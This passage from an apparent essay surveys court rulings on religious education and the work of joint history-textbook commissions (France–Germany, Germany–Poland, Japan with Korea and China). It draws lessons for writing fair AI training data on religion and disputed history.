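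Judge Verdross, dissenting, agreed that the lessons weren't indoctrination. But he thought that information about sexual practices, unlike basic biology, could affect a child's conscience even when objective, and that parents should have been able to refuse it. On his view, even a single couple whose convictions nobody else shared would have this right. Such a rule would be hard to apply to a history lesson or a chatbot, since almost any accurate statement offends someone's convictions.

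In 1997 Norway merged Christianity and philosophy into one compulsory subject, known as KRL. Parents could have their children excused from only parts of it, and several humanist families sued. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the families by nine votes to eight in *Folgero and Others v. Norway* (2007).

The nine judges accepted that Christianity could take up about half of the curriculum, given its place in Norwegian history, but they objected to how differently the curriculum treated it from other religions. The law called for "thorough" knowledge of the Bible and Christianity but not of other religions. Pupils in grades 5 to 7 had to learn the fundamentals of the Christian faith, but only the "main features" of Islam, Judaism, Hinduism and Buddhism. Lessons could include prayers and hymns, and a stated aim of Norwegian schooling was to help give pupils a Christian upbringing.

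Partial exemption didn't make up for this. Parents had to find out in advance what a teacher planned to do. Unless the activity was clearly religious, they also had to give reasons for objecting, which might reveal their private beliefs. A child excused from praying might still have to stay and watch the others pray.

The eight dissenters read the same texts and saw only a difference in quantity. They pointed out that the law forbade preaching and that the aim of a Christian upbringing depended on the parents' agreement. About 86 per cent of Norwegians belonged to the state church. The dissenters also thought it reasonable to expect parents to read the curriculum and explain an objection, and said the majority had gone beyond the case by examining how exemptions worked. Judge Zupančič, one of the nine in the majority, wrote separately that the court shouldn't have heard the case because other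 families from the same Norwegian lawsuit had taken the matter to a United Nations committee. The narrow result makes *Folgerø* an uncertain guide to borderline cases, although both sides applied the test from *Kjeldsen*.

The majority's way of reading a syllabus would also work on a training dataset. A dataset could contain far more records about Christianity than about Islam and still be fair, but it would be unfair if its target answers stated Christian doctrine as true and Islamic doctrine only as what Muslims believe. Counting the records for each religion would not reveal this difference.

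In *Hasan and Eylem Zengin v. Turkey* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously against Turkey. The Zengins are Alevis, a large religious minority in Turkey whose beliefs and rituals differ in many ways from those of Sunni Islam. Their daughter had to attend classes in "religious culture and ethics", where pupils memorised passages of the Koran and studied the daily prayers but learned nothing about the basics of the Alevi faith. The government argued that the syllabus did not take the views of any branch of Islam into account. The judges found that it taught the Sunni understanding of Islam, and that covering two Alevi figures in the ninth grade did not make up for the gap.

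Turkey exempted only Christian and Jewish children from the course. If it was really about different religions, the judges saw no reason to make it compulsory only for Muslims, and if it taught Islam, it shouldn't have been compulsory. They added that a neutral state may not assess whether a religious belief is legitimate.

A model can make the same mistake as the Turkish syllabus without anyone intending it. If asked how Muslims worship, it will probably describe the mosque and the five daily prayers, because most text about Islam does. Many Alevis instead gather in a building called a cemevi for the cem, a worship ceremony with music and ritual movement. An answer that describes the practices of the largest branch needs to name that branch.

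Turkey's Alevis had to go to court repeatedly. In 2005, fourteen of them asked the education ministry to consult their community's leaders about the syllabus, and the ministry refused, according to Law & Religion UK's *The ECtHR, Turkish Alevis and the rights of religious minorities* (2014). They won their case in 2014. In 2016, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Alevis in *İzzettin Doğan and Others v. Turkey*, which challenged the state's refusal to give them the religious services it provided to Sunnis.

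In March 2007, while *Folgerø* was still before the court, scholars, lawyers, educators and policy makers met in Toledo, Spain, under the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which then had 56 member states. Their meeting led to the non-binding *Toledo Guiding Principles on Teaching about Religions and Beliefs in Public Schools*. The guide covers teaching *about* religions rather than instruction in one, and the OSCE (2007) said it was meant to help education ministries and schools, including religious schools, do this fairly. Under the principles, teaching should be accurate, based on sound scholarship and respectful of believers, and ministries should consult a broad range of religious and non-religious groups. Ministries also need scholars, because consultation can reveal that a description of a ritual is wrong or insulting but can't show that a historical claim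 is true.

The convention binds states, so it gives no one a direct claim against OpenAI. But it covers "any functions" that a state assumes in education. If a European ministry supplied a chatbot to its schools, the chatbot's answers about religion would probably have to meet the same standard as a textbook, though no court seems to have ruled on this.

### Who writes the syllabus

Until recently, only representatives of the Catholic, Presbyterian and Methodist churches and the Church of Ireland drafted Northern Ireland's core syllabus for religious education. In 2002 the education minister asked the four churches to consider including other faiths. They added two faiths, for pupils over eleven, and proposed only a modest amount of teaching time for them. The Northern Ireland Council for Ethnic Minorities thought the process so flawed that it refused to take part formally in the public consultation,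 but the minister accepted the churches' proposals.

A father in a non-religious family noticed that his daughter had begun repeating a school prayer at snack time and believed that God had made the world. The UK Supreme Court decided their case, *In the matter of an application by JR87 and another*, in November 2025. The lower courts had found that the religious education syllabus was not objective, critical and pluralistic. Lord Stephens called this the "inevitable consequence" of leaving the drafting to four churches that seek to promote Christianity as an absolute truth. For example, the syllabus told teachers to have pupils consider the respect due to creation, "which is the gift of God". Like the Korean training question about why Dokdo belongs to South Korea, this instruction takes a disputed claim for granted.

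The Supreme Court held that the parents' right to withdraw their daughter did not make the teaching lawful, even though parents in Northern Ireland need not give a reason, whereas Norwegian parents often had to. She would have been the only child in a small school to leave the room, and her parents reasonably feared that this would stigmatise her. Sandberg (2025), in *Religious Education in Northern Ireland*, cautions that the judgment is narrower than the headlines suggested. Christianity can remain the main faith that pupils study, and some of the reasoning depended on the size of the school. Still, a ministry that trained an AI classroom assistant to teach one faith as true could hardly defend itself by arguing that the assistant can be switched off.

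A new group, chaired by the education professor Noel Purdy, has since drafted a replacement syllabus. The Department of Education's *Consultation on the Religious Education Core Syllabus* (2026) ran from July to September 2026.

In England, a local agreed syllabus conference sets the religious education syllabus for state schools without a religious character, while Catholic schools follow one set by their bishops, according to the Catholic Education Service's *CES statement on Religious Education being included in the National Curriculum*. Each local council must convene a conference at least every five years. The conference has four committees, representing the Church of England, other denominations and religions, teachers' associations, and the council itself. Each committee has one vote, and the conference can recommend a syllabus only if all four agree. If they can't, the education secretary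 appoints a group with experience in religious education, which hears the committees and the council and then writes the syllabus.

This procedure gives a veto to every committee but not to every religion. The Church of England has its own committee, while Catholics, Muslims, Hindus, Sikhs and Jews usually share one. A committee can cast its vote without all its members agreeing, so a conference can "unanimously" approve a passage on Hinduism that its only Hindu member opposed. Humanists UK's *SACREs/SACs and ASCs* (2012) explains that humanists sit on the standing councils that advise local authorities on the subject, but it took a High Court ruling in 2023 to establish that Kent's council couldn't reject one merely because humanism isn't a religion.

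The government proposes to bring religious education into the national curriculum for the first time. A group of education professionals and representatives of religious and non-religious organisations wrote the draft, according to the Religious Education Council's *Responses to DfE announcement on NCRE consultation* (2026). The Department for Education's *Education for all* (2026) opened a public consultation that runs from 30 November 2026 to 7 February 2027. Schools are due to start teaching the new national curriculum in September 2028. Schools with a religious character, about a third of the state schools in England, would keep their own arrangements but have due regard to the national benchmark, according to RE Hubs' *Historic Day for Religious Education in England*. Elsewhere, the Catholic Education Service expects the local advisory councils to stay involved within a national framework.

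The argument for this change is that teaching quality varies from place to place and a common standard would help. The change would also move much of the decision from local committees that can each block a syllabus to a national process in which ministers have the final say. In April 2026 the government was asked in Parliament who would decide whether the sector had reached a consensus. Education minister Georgia Gould (2026), in *Religion*, defined "the sector" as a broad range of faith and secular voices and pointed to the drafting group's independence from government. A broad group is an improvement on four churches, but this definition does not specify how to tell when the group agrees, whereas the agreed syllabus conferences have an exact rule for that.

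### California's textbooks on Hinduism

In California, the dispute was over who could speak for a religion. The State Board of Education takes public comments before approving schoolbooks up to the eighth grade. In 2005, while it was reviewing sixth-grade books on the ancient world, two American Hindu groups, the Vedic Foundation and the Hindu Education Foundation, submitted long lists of edits.

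Some of the edits fixed plain errors, such as a passage stating that Hindi is written in the Arabic alphabet instead of Devanagari. Others changed a historical claim into a religious one. For example, one book stated that men in ancient India had many more rights than women. The proposed replacement was that men and women had different duties and rights, and that women were among the sages who received the Vedas, Hinduism's oldest scriptures. Historians can test the original statement against laws and inscriptions, but the replacement includes a belief about revelation. Further edits weakened the link between Hinduism and caste, rejected the theory that speakers of Indo-Aryan languages had migrated into India, and presented the many Hindu deities as forms of one God.

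Michael Witzel, a professor of Sanskrit at Harvard, wrote to the board in November 2005 with the support of dozens of scholars. They argued that the edits supported a Hindu nationalist account of the past. The board's curriculum commission still recommended many of the edits that December. The board then brought in more experts, and in March 2006 it kept many of the factual corrections but rejected most of the contested edits on caste, women and migration.

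The Hindu groups had a fair complaint about equal treatment. Jewish, Christian and Muslim organisations also comment on California's books, which often describe those religions largely in terms their followers would recognise. Hindu parents could reasonably ask why the chapter on their religion dwelt on its social failings. But the fair remedy is to describe the beliefs and social history of each religion, rather than let each community remove the history it dislikes.

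The Hindu American Foundation sued the board. In September 2006 a state judge found that the books' content met California's legal standards. The foundation won only on procedure, because state law required the board to formally adopt its rules for reviewing textbooks and it had never done so. The judge left the books in schools because withdrawing them would have disrupted teaching. Checking whether the board had followed state law was much easier for a court than settling the history of the Vedic age.

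Many people of Indian origin opposed the edits. Dalits, whom the caste system treated as untouchable, objected that playing down caste would erase their history, and groups including the Dalit Freedom Network wrote to the board. Supporters of the edits said the network had close ties to evangelical Christians and so could not speak for Hindus. Some Dalits are Hindus and others have left Hinduism because of caste, but both groups have evidence about how caste works from the way Hindus treated them.

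The argument returned in 2016, when California revised the guidelines for its history courses. A group of South Asia scholars proposed writing "South Asia" instead of "India" in some passages about the ancient past, partly because much of the Indus civilisation lay in what is now Pakistan. Hindu groups saw this as erasing India and campaigned against it. South Asian Histories for All, a coalition of Dalit activists and Muslim, Sikh and other groups, campaigned to keep caste in the text. The board kept "India" in most places and told teachers to explain caste as a social and cultural structure as well as a religious belief.

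A developer that asked "the Hindu community" to check records on caste would meet the same disagreement. If it asked only the best-organised group, it would get a clear answer quickly but might never learn that Dalits objected.

### Islamic models

Religious institutions and companies have begun to build their own systems. Fanar, an Arabic model from a research institute at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, became public in late 2024. It handles questions about Islam separately, answering them from passages found in a collection of Islamic texts. Whoever chooses the texts decides which scholars the model can quote, and a search for a ruling may return one school's view without showing that another school disagrees.

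In August 2025 the Malaysian company Zetrix AI launched NurAI, which it markets as aligned with Islamic law. Malaysia's national fatwa committee ruled in 1996 that the country's Muslims should follow only Sunni teaching, and most Malaysian states restrict Shia Islam. If a developer treated such a body as the authority on Islam, its model could present Shia beliefs as errors. A Malaysian religious office might want that, but Shia users in Iraq or Lebanon would get a Malaysian ruling on their own faith.

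Rival schools within Sunni Islam are easier to separate, because each usually regards the others as legitimate. Farah Atif and colleagues separated them in 2025 with FiqhQA, a test of Islamic rulings that labels each answer with one of the four main Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali). GPT-4o was the most accurate model, while Fanar and Google's Gemini were better at declining to answer when they didn't have the answer. All the models did worse in Arabic than in English. These models are now out of date, but labelling rulings by school is still a good idea for training data, since a ruling can be correct for a Hanafi and wrong for a Shafi'i. The labels don't cover the Shia schools, so a developer using them for "Islam" in general would repeat Turkey's omission of the Alevis.

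As with history and territory, clear cases of a ministry writing religious fine-tuning records for a foreign company's model are hard to find.

### A target answer on Muhammad's successor

Sunni and Shia Muslims have disagreed since the seventh century about who should have led the community after Muhammad. A Sunni ministry might supply a record answering "Did Muhammad name Ali as his successor?" with "No, he left the choice to the community, which chose Abu Bakr." A Shia seminary might supply "Yes, he appointed Ali at Ghadir Khumm by God's command." A developer could use this target answer instead:

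> Shia Muslims believe that Muhammad named Ali his successor at Ghadir Khumm in 632, when he called Ali the *mawla* of the believers. Sunni Muslims reject this reading and usually take *mawla* to mean a friend or ally. Historians find that Abu Bakr became the first caliph that year. Many accept that Muhammad praised Ali at Ghadir Khumm, but the surviving accounts were written later and do not settle what he meant.

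| Part of the answer | Kind of claim | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Shia Muslims believe that he did" | What adherents believe | Shia texts, scholars and ordinary believers |
| "Sunni Muslims reject this reading" | What another branch rejects | Sunni texts, scholars and ordinary believers |
| "Abu Bakr became the first caliph" | A settled historical claim | Early sources, whichever branch preserved them |
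| "do not settle what he meant" | Historians' judgement of the evidence | An earlier source or a better reading of the existing ones |

The third and fourth parts need historians, who may belong to either branch or neither. The first two need reviewers from the communities described, and more than one from each. For example, some Zaydis, a Shia group found mainly in Yemen, hold that Muhammad indicated Ali by describing his qualities without naming him outright, so they could fairly ask for the wording "most Shia Muslims".

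Many believers would dislike this answer because it treats a sacred truth as one opinion among several. Someone who asks "As a Shia, what should I believe about Ghadir Khumm?" has already chosen a tradition, so the model can explain Shia teaching without repeating the Sunni objection in every sentence. The wording can also mislead if a developer applies it mechanically. "Historians find" would be the wrong way to introduce a claim that God commanded Ali's appointment, since historical methods can't test that. "Dalits believe that they suffered discrimination" would also be wrong, because it presents a well-documented fact as a matter of faith.

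A developer would need to test the answer in Persian and Arabic as well as English, because much of the Persian text on the subject comes from Iran, where Shia Islam is the official religion, while most Arabic speakers are Sunni.

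## How joint textbook commissions settle disputes between states

Historians from hostile countries have worked for about a century on the problem facing a developer who wants both Sunni and Shia reviewers to accept one answer. A joint textbook commission is a group of scholars from two or more countries who agree on how schoolbooks should treat their shared history. Unlike South Korea's embassies, which represent one country when they report errors in foreign textbooks, scholars on a commission need their counterparts from the other country to accept the wording.

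West German historians agreed on common texts with their French and Polish colleagues. Official talks between Japan and its neighbours mostly produced separate papers by each side. The difference partly reflects politics, but also how the scholars worked and what they set out to write.

### France and Germany

Historians and history teachers helped turn France and Germany against each other, as Defrance and Pfeil describe in *Annäherung, Aussöhnung, Kooperation* (2013). Some of them later tried to repair the damage. *Disarming Hatred* (Siegel and Harjes, 2017) covers these efforts from the First World War to the Cold War.

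In 1951 French and German historians met in Paris and Mainz and agreed on a list of theses about disputed questions in European history. Pierre Renouvin and Gerhard Ritter, among the best-known historians in their countries, played leading roles. Teachers' associations organised the talks, and schools and publishers were free to ignore the result. Georg Eckert, one of the organisers, founded an institute in Braunschweig that year to improve textbooks. It was renamed the Georg Eckert Institute after he died in 1974 and has since supported textbook talks in many countries.

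The most sensitive thesis concerned the outbreak of war in 1914. French schoolbooks had blamed Germany, and German ones had blamed its enemies. The historians agreed that the documents did not support attributing "the conscious will" for a European war to any one government or people.

In 1961 the Hamburg historian Fritz Fischer challenged the agreement, arguing from German records that Germany's leaders had accepted, and perhaps wanted, a much wider war. Ritter became one of his fiercest critics. Many historians now think Germany deserves more blame than the agreement assigned it. A text signed by scholars from both sides may therefore be wrong, and a developer who used one as corrective data would need to check it against later research.

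A Franco-German youth parliament in Berlin proposed the joint textbook *Histoire/Geschichte* in January 2003, when its members met President Jacques Chirac and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder. Ten historians, five from each country, worked on the first volume, according to EuroClio's *Histoire/Geschichte (2006)* (2018). The French publisher Nathan and the German publisher Klett brought out the three volumes in 2006, 2008 and 2011, starting with the years since 1945 and working backwards. For the later volumes, French and German schoolteachers wrote in pairs.

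All 16 German states approved the first volume of the Franco-German history textbook, which no other textbook had achieved, according to DW's *Joint German-French History Book a History-Maker Itself*. French schools need no state approval for their books, so teachers there could choose it themselves. The book's teaching methods were less new than its joint authorship. In *The Franco-German history textbook from the perspective of specialist didactics*, Körber (2009) found that political history dominated and that most newer topics were missing.

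The book was approved but did not reach most classrooms. Teachers have used it mainly in bilingual classes, and a book that has to fit two countries' curricula goes out of date when either country changes its own. Reliable figures for its use are hard to find. On 1 December 2025 the Franco-German Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of both parliaments, called for a renewed version in *Für ein deutsch-französisches Geschichtsbuch* (2025). This suggests that the existing volumes were not widely used.

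### How Germans and Poles wrote a common text

The German-Polish commission is the best documented. *Transnationale Wissenschafts- und Verhandlungskultur* (Strobel 2015) reconstructs its work from ministry files, members' letters, recordings of early conferences and interviews. An attempt at similar talks in the 1950s failed because of the Cold War. In December 1970 West Germany signed a treaty accepting Poland's western border, and in February 1972 the two countries' national UNESCO commissions brought historians and geographers together in Warsaw.

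Poland and West Germany each formally chose their own members, though a small group from both countries informally discussed whom to choose. Members had no fixed terms. Poland's communist government kept out outspoken critics of the system, and few strongly conservative historians took part on the West German side. Officials from Polish ministries regularly sat in on the talks, and some of the Polish scholars cooperated with the secret police.

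The founding agreement did not specify who would set the agenda. At first the two chairmen, Eckert and the Polish sociologist Władysław Markiewicz, settled much of it between them. Later a joint presidium of about five to seven people from each side planned the conferences. It decided by consensus, so a larger or better organised delegation could not outvote the other.

The members spoke German at their meetings, which saved time and let them talk without interpreters. But the Poles had to argue about their own history in a foreign language, and most of the Germans could not read Polish scholarship in the original.

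The commission's members began with the easier periods and published 14 recommendations within days of first meeting. For the difficult years after 1945, each side first reviewed the other country's schoolbooks. This let members criticise beliefs held in the other country without attacking their colleagues, except when they reviewed a Polish textbook by one of the members, Marian Wojciechowski.

Each delegation then wrote an account of its own country since the war. The historian Gerard Labuda called these accounts wish lists. Each side could see what the other most wanted in the text, comment on it and send back a counter-draft.

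In April 1975 the commission agreed on the text about the post-war years during a night of talks in Braunschweig. The next morning the leaders of the Polish delegation withdrew their consent. Strobel concludes from the files that they probably did so because of political pressure in Warsaw, since the Polish foreign ministry was following the drafts closely and wanted a more favourable text. He found no evidence that West German officials had interfered with the wording. The Foreign Office in Bonn said in an internal note that the eventual text was acceptable, though it did not match the government's view in every detail.

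The delegations tried again in Warsaw that September. They sat separately and exchanged proposed wording by messenger. When the talks stalled, the Poles suggested dividing the subject into 19 parts, marking off those both sides agreed on and leaving the rest for later. As late as the third day, the members considered printing their differing views side by side. Strobel thinks this option took pressure off the talks and made agreement easier. The members, joined by a Polish diplomat, still argued for hours over single words in the final text.

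The commission openly recorded one failure, on the Teutonic Order, a medieval crusading order that conquered Prussia and fought several wars with Poland. Members held a special conference about it in Toruń in 1974, but both sides kept to their positions. Afterwards they quarrelled over whether a Polish translation of German papers could use the order's usual Polish name, which the Germans considered insulting. The published recommendation reports that Polish schoolbooks emphasised the order's military expansion and West German ones its civilising and missionary work, and that the subject needed "further thorough treatment". Strobel suspects that the Poles also needed one subject on which they could show critics at home that they had not given way.

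### The word for the expulsions

During and after the Second World War, about 12 million Germans fled or had to leave eastern Europe, many of them from land that became Polish. West Germans called this *Vertreibung*, "expulsion". The Polish members wanted the word removed from schoolbooks because they considered it emotional and inaccurate. They also complained that West German books did not mention how Germany had expelled Poles during the occupation. Eckert answered that the books could not leave out something that had happened to millions of their readers' relatives.

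The members argued about the wording in Warsaw in October 1974 until late at night, and had to cancel a trip to Gdańsk. Markiewicz later recalled that the phrase "forced resettlement" had settled the argument. The text describes four stages without calling any of them *Vertreibung* (expulsion). People first fled or were evacuated before the war ended. Polish authorities then deported others, and forced resettlement under an Allied agreement followed. In later years, some left individually to join their families.

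In its recommendation, the commission attributes two loaded terms to the sides that used them, without adopting either. It notes that in West Germany "all these groups" came under the term *Heimatvertriebene*, meaning people expelled from their homeland. It adds that Poles regard those among them who proclaim a right to that homeland as "a stronghold of revisionism".

The four stages are more precise than the single word, since someone who fled the Soviet army in January 1945 had a different experience from someone officials put on a train in 1946. But the text avoids the word that most of those affected used for what had happened to them. When the complete recommendations appeared in 1976, the missing word caused a public dispute, as Porta Polonica's *The German-Polish Textbook Commission* describes. Christian Democrats and organisations of expellees accused the commission of falsifying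 history. Mertineit, Hupka and Graßmann (1977) contributed to a West German political journal's issue on the recommendations. Walter Mertineit was by then the commission's German chairman, and Herbert Hupka was a leading politician among the expellees.

Each side told its critics that it had won. The Polish chairmen reported to Warsaw that the word did not appear, and the Germans pointed out that no Polish schoolbook had ever said so much about the subject. The compromise allowed the commission to finish its text, but members argued about the word again at a conference in Poznań in 1987. German schoolbooks still use the word, though they now discuss the events alongside the forced migrations of other peoples.

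### What they left out

Agreement also depended on leaving out two events. The recommendations omit the pact that Germany and the Soviet Union signed in August 1939, which had a secret protocol dividing Poland between them. They also omit the Soviet secret police's massacre of about 22,000 Polish officers and other prisoners in 1940, thousands of them in the forest of Katyn. Moscow blamed the Germans for the massacre until 1990.

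The commission justified such gaps by saying that it covered only relations between Germans and Poles. That is a poor reason for omitting the pact, since Germany signed it and Poland was its victim. The real reason was that Polish historians could not put their names to a text about Soviet crimes while Poland belonged to the Soviet bloc.

Members sometimes raised such subjects in private. In 1985 the Foreign Office in Bonn asked Mertineit to bring up a new monument in Warsaw that called the dead of Katyn "victims of fascism". Markiewicz, who had recently lost the Polish chairmanship, suggested the inscription might mean that Nazi aggression had created the circumstances in which the massacre happened. He added that he would understand if this did not satisfy his colleagues. The commission made no public statement.

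West German critics accused the commission of giving up scholarly principles. Strobel replies, probably rightly, that ignoring political limits altogether would have put the whole commission at risk. But the recommendations mislead readers because they openly record a dispute about a medieval order, on which historians could reasonably disagree, yet omit Katyn, where the evidence for Soviet guilt was already strong. A teacher who read the recommendations, or a model trained on them, would learn that the first subject was disputed but could not tell that anything was missing on the second.

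Quick agreement can also mean that both sides are avoiding a subject. The commission dealt with the Second World War early and with little trouble. Strobel suspects that neither delegation wanted a long discussion. Talking about the Polish resistance would have led to the Soviet Union's conduct during the Warsaw Uprising of 1944, and some of the German scholars had served in the German army or in Nazi organisations.

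The two countries also never agreed on whether schools had to follow the recommendations. Poland wanted West Germany to enforce them and claimed that it had already done so itself, which was untrue. The West German government answered that the federal states ran the schools and that authors and publishers should decide. Enno Meyer, a German teacher who reviewed Polish schoolbooks for the commission each year, called the results "meagre". Polish researchers later found that the picture of West Germany as a militarist enemy softened in the 1970s but did not disappear until the late 1980s. According to Strobel, no large study has yet separated the commission's influence on schoolbooks from the effects of other changes.

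### The German-Polish textbook and a change of government

After 1990 the commission could discuss topics it had left out, and in 2008 both governments asked it to help produce a textbook. Germany's foreign ministry and state education ministers shared responsibility for the project with three Polish ministries, while the commission's two chairmen oversaw the scholarship, according to the series website, Europa – Unsere Geschichte. The Georg Eckert Institute's *Europa* lists four volumes, whose title means "Europe – Our History", published in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020. They show events from several perspectives and explain why Poles and Germans often remember them differently.

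Poland's nationalist Law and Justice government approved the first three volumes of the German-Polish history textbook but objected to the fourth, which covers the years since 1939. DW's *German-Polish history textbook finally approved in Poland* (2024) reports complaints that the volume had too little on the Catholic Church, gave the Berlin Wall too much space at the expense of the Polish trade union Solidarity, and was too critical of the Warsaw Uprising. Grzegorz Kucharczyk, a historian of Prussia, wrote one of the unfavourable reviews. Robert Traba, who had co-chaired the commission, replied that Kucharczyk had presented his own version of history instead of assessing the book, according to DW's *The abandoned German-Polish textbook project* (2022).

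Some of these complaints were reasonable for a ministry to raise. How many pages Polish pupils should read about the Church, for example, is a matter of emphasis. But a schoolbook that includes criticism of the uprising describes the debate correctly, because historians have long argued over whether its leaders should have started it, given how little chance they had and how many civilians died.

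Notes from Poland reports that the authors appealed to the presidents of both countries without success. The publisher then withdrew its application so that the ministry could not formally reject the book. Teachers could still use it as extra material, but less money was available for that, and most preferred approved books to avoid annoying their superiors. In July 2024, after a change of government, the ministry approved the whole series. DW mentions no new evidence or rewriting in between. A single ministry had kept a text agreed on by scholars from two countries out of ordinary use for four years.

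The series had sold about 30,000 copies by the end of 2023. Few Polish teachers had used it by the time of the approval, and the German state of Bavaria did not use it because it lacked a regional focus. According to the Georg Eckert Institute, the commission's chairmen still regard the series as a success, partly because other German publishers have begun to include more Polish history. This would matter if it lasts, since far more pupils use those publishers' books. But the chairmen are judging their own project, and Strobel noted in 2015 that German schoolbooks usually gave the Warsaw Uprising only a sentence or two.

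### Japan and South Korea

In 2001 Japan's education ministry, which must approve schoolbooks, passed one that many Koreans considered nationalist. After the resulting dispute, Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi of Japan and President Kim Dae-jung of South Korea agreed that October to have scholars from both countries study their shared history.

The first group worked from 2002 to 2005 and published 1,900 pages setting out each side's views on subjects such as Japan's colonial rule of Korea from 1910 to 1945. Members said it had been "impossible" to map out a collective view, according to The Japan Times' *Gaps dog history study with South Korea* (2005).

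A second group, with 17 scholars from each country, started in June 2007. It spent its first meeting mainly on deciding how to proceed, according to History News Network's *South Korea, Japan history talks enter new phase*. It had separate panels for ancient, medieval and modern history and, for the first time, one for textbooks. Its March 2010 report was longer still, at 2,200 pages, History News Network reports.

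The textbook panel was the most contentious. According to The Japan Times' *Mutual understanding of history* (2010), Korean members said that Japanese schoolbooks had included less and less since 1996 about the women, many of them Korean, whom Japan's military used as sex slaves. A Japanese member argued that South Korea's efforts to remove imperial Japanese thinking after 1945 had eventually turned anti-Japanese. Both claims could be true, but the two sides were criticizing each other's schools, and the panel had no common text to work on.

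The scholars did agree on some ancient history. An eighth-century Japanese chronicle mentions a "Japanese government office" in southern Korea, which older Japanese books had cited as evidence that Japan once ruled there. Members of the second group agreed that the name did not suit whatever Japanese presence had existed.

The historians could not agree on the 1910 treaty by which Japan annexed Korea. Most South Koreans hold that it was never valid, because Japan imposed it by force. Japan holds that it was valid at the time. Diplomats faced the same problem when the two countries established relations in 1965, and wrote that the old treaties "are already null and void". South Korea could read this as void from the beginning, and Japan as void since the end of its rule. The wording allowed both governments to sign, but it left the historians without an agreed answer to start from.

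Lee (2015) argues that the comparison with Europe is unfair to these talks. Germany's dialogues with France and Poland dealt with war between neighbouring states, and most European countries have not begun textbook talks with their former colonies. A fairer comparison might be a commission between France and Algeria, or Britain and India. On this view, starting the talks at all was an achievement.

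### Japan and China

The Japanese and Chinese governments began a similar project in 2006. Kawashima (2010) writes in *The Three Phases of Japan-China Joint-History Research* that its main purpose was to take history out of politics and promote mutual understanding in the spirit of "agree to disagree". Ten historians from each country took part, with Shinichi Kitaoka of the University of Tokyo and Bu Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences as chairmen. They published 26 papers, half by each side, according to The Japan Times' *Japan China history report to break new ground* (2010).

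In the papers published in January 2010, both sides described Japan's war in China from 1937 to 1945 as an "act of aggression", according to History News Network's *New study on Nanking fails to bridge Japan, China history divide*. The format did not require them to agree on this. They disagreed about how many people Japanese troops killed after taking Nanjing in 1937. The Chinese paper cited a 1947 war crimes tribunal's finding of more than 300,000 victims. The Japanese paper gave 200,000 as the upper limit and mentioned much lower estimates. The estimates differ partly because historians count deaths over different areas and periods and disagree about whether to include captured soldiers.

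A reader of both papers can therefore see that the historians agree the massacre happened but disagree on the number killed. A single compromise figure would have made this less clear. The distinction is easily lost when others report the result. China Daily's *Japan admits war 'act of agression'* (2010) credited the finding to Japan, although historians had written the papers and the Japanese government had not adopted them as its own account.

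Kitaoka was modest about what the project could do. He called a shared understanding of the conflict and of responsibility for it "a very difficult matter", in a passage reproduced in Foreign Press Center Japan's *Looking at Japan China Relations 70 Years after WWII* (2015).

The historians also studied the years after 1945, but none of that research was published. The Japan Times reported that the two sides withheld it because they disagreed about events including the suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. AsiaNews' *Chinese and Japanese study the difficult history of their relations* reports that the historians finished in the summer of 2008 and seem to have worked freely, but political intervention, mostly from China, delayed the release of the rest.

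This omission was larger than the German-Polish silence about Katyn, since it covered more than sixty years. It was also more honest, because the public knew the papers existed and that someone had withheld them.

Parallel papers record disagreement without requiring anyone to sign a sentence they consider false, and readers can compare the evidence each side relies on. But neither author has to answer the other's best point, and equal length can create false balance. The papers are also hard to use in a classroom, because few teachers will read 2,200 pages to prepare a lesson. The Israeli and Palestinian teachers who worked with PRIME instead put their two narratives on the same page for pupils.

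### Printing the sources in Southeast Europe

The Joint History Project avoided writing either a common account or separate national ones. According to the American Historical Association, it began in 1999 at the Center for Democracy and Reconciliation in Southeast Europe, a Greek-based organisation that businessmen and diplomats from the region had founded the year before. The project produced four workbooks in 2005, on subjects from the Ottoman Empire to the Second World War, and two more in 2016 that continue to 2008 and include the Yugoslav wars.

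The workbooks reprint letters, laws, newspaper articles, pictures and other sources from different sides, with questions for pupils. According to EuroClio's *Joint History Project I (2005)* (2019), 14 historians and teachers selected the material for the first set, 70 history teachers evaluated it at meetings, and six editors made the final choice. Five experts then reviewed the books. The historian Christina Koulouri, who led the editorial work, said the aim was to rewrite history "through a lesson of method rather than content", according to *Joint History Books* by the European Fund for the Balkans.

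The authors had no joint narrative to negotiate, but they had to decide how far to vouch for their sources. Exit's *Joint History Books* quotes them as saying that they "in no way, vouch for the objectivity or the authenticity" of the sources. This disclaimer allowed them to print propaganda that a Greek or Turkish pupil's grandparents might have believed, without endorsing it. But the editors still chose which sources pupils would see, and the method depends on a good teacher to help pupils tell an accurate report from a false one printed beside it.

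The workbooks supplement ordinary schoolbooks, and schools do not have to use them. Exit reports 2,000 participating teachers, 50,000 students informed and 74,000 downloads in 2017. These figures measure the project's reach, but not how many pupils worked through the sources.

### Why some commissions reached agreement

People who study joint textbook commissions usually attribute success to an earlier political settlement, independent scholars, enough time and a neutral host. Each explanation fits some of the evidence.

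| Talks | Earlier political settlement | Scholars' independence | Years since 1945 at the start | Host | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany, 1951 | First steps towards economic union | High | 6 | Teachers' associations | Common theses |
| Germany and Poland, 1972–1976 | Treaty of 1970 accepting the border | Limited in Poland | 27 | National UNESCO commissions | Common text with major gaps |
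| Japan and South Korea, 2002–2010 | Treaty of 1965, ambiguous about 1910 | High | 57 | None | Parallel papers |
| Japan and China, 2006–2010 | Peace treaty of 1978 | Limited in China, at least over publication | 61 | None | Parallel papers, with the post-war years withheld |

The time since the disputed events explains the least about whether a commission reaches agreement. The French and Germans agreed six years after a war, while the Japanese and South Koreans could not agree about events that few living people remembered. Regular meetings among the same members may matter more. Many of the same Germans and Poles met for years and came to trust one another, whereas the Japanese and South Korean governments let two years pass between their first group and their second.

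A settlement seems to help only if it covers the point in dispute. The 1970 treaty between Bonn and Warsaw dealt with the border, which had been the most dangerous question between them. Japan had treaties with both of its neighbours, but the one with South Korea was deliberately unclear about whether colonial rule had been legal.

Independence affects what the scholars can write more than whether they agree. The Polish members had the least freedom of all the scholars who produced a common text, and their foreign ministry's wish for an agreement probably helped them reach one. To reach it, they stayed silent about Soviet crimes. In 2005, historians, teachers and activists from China, Japan and South Korea, working unofficially, published a joint schoolbook. This shows that a common East Asian text was possible, at least among people who already shared a critical view of nationalism. It doesn't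 show whether more conservative scholars from the three countries could have signed it.

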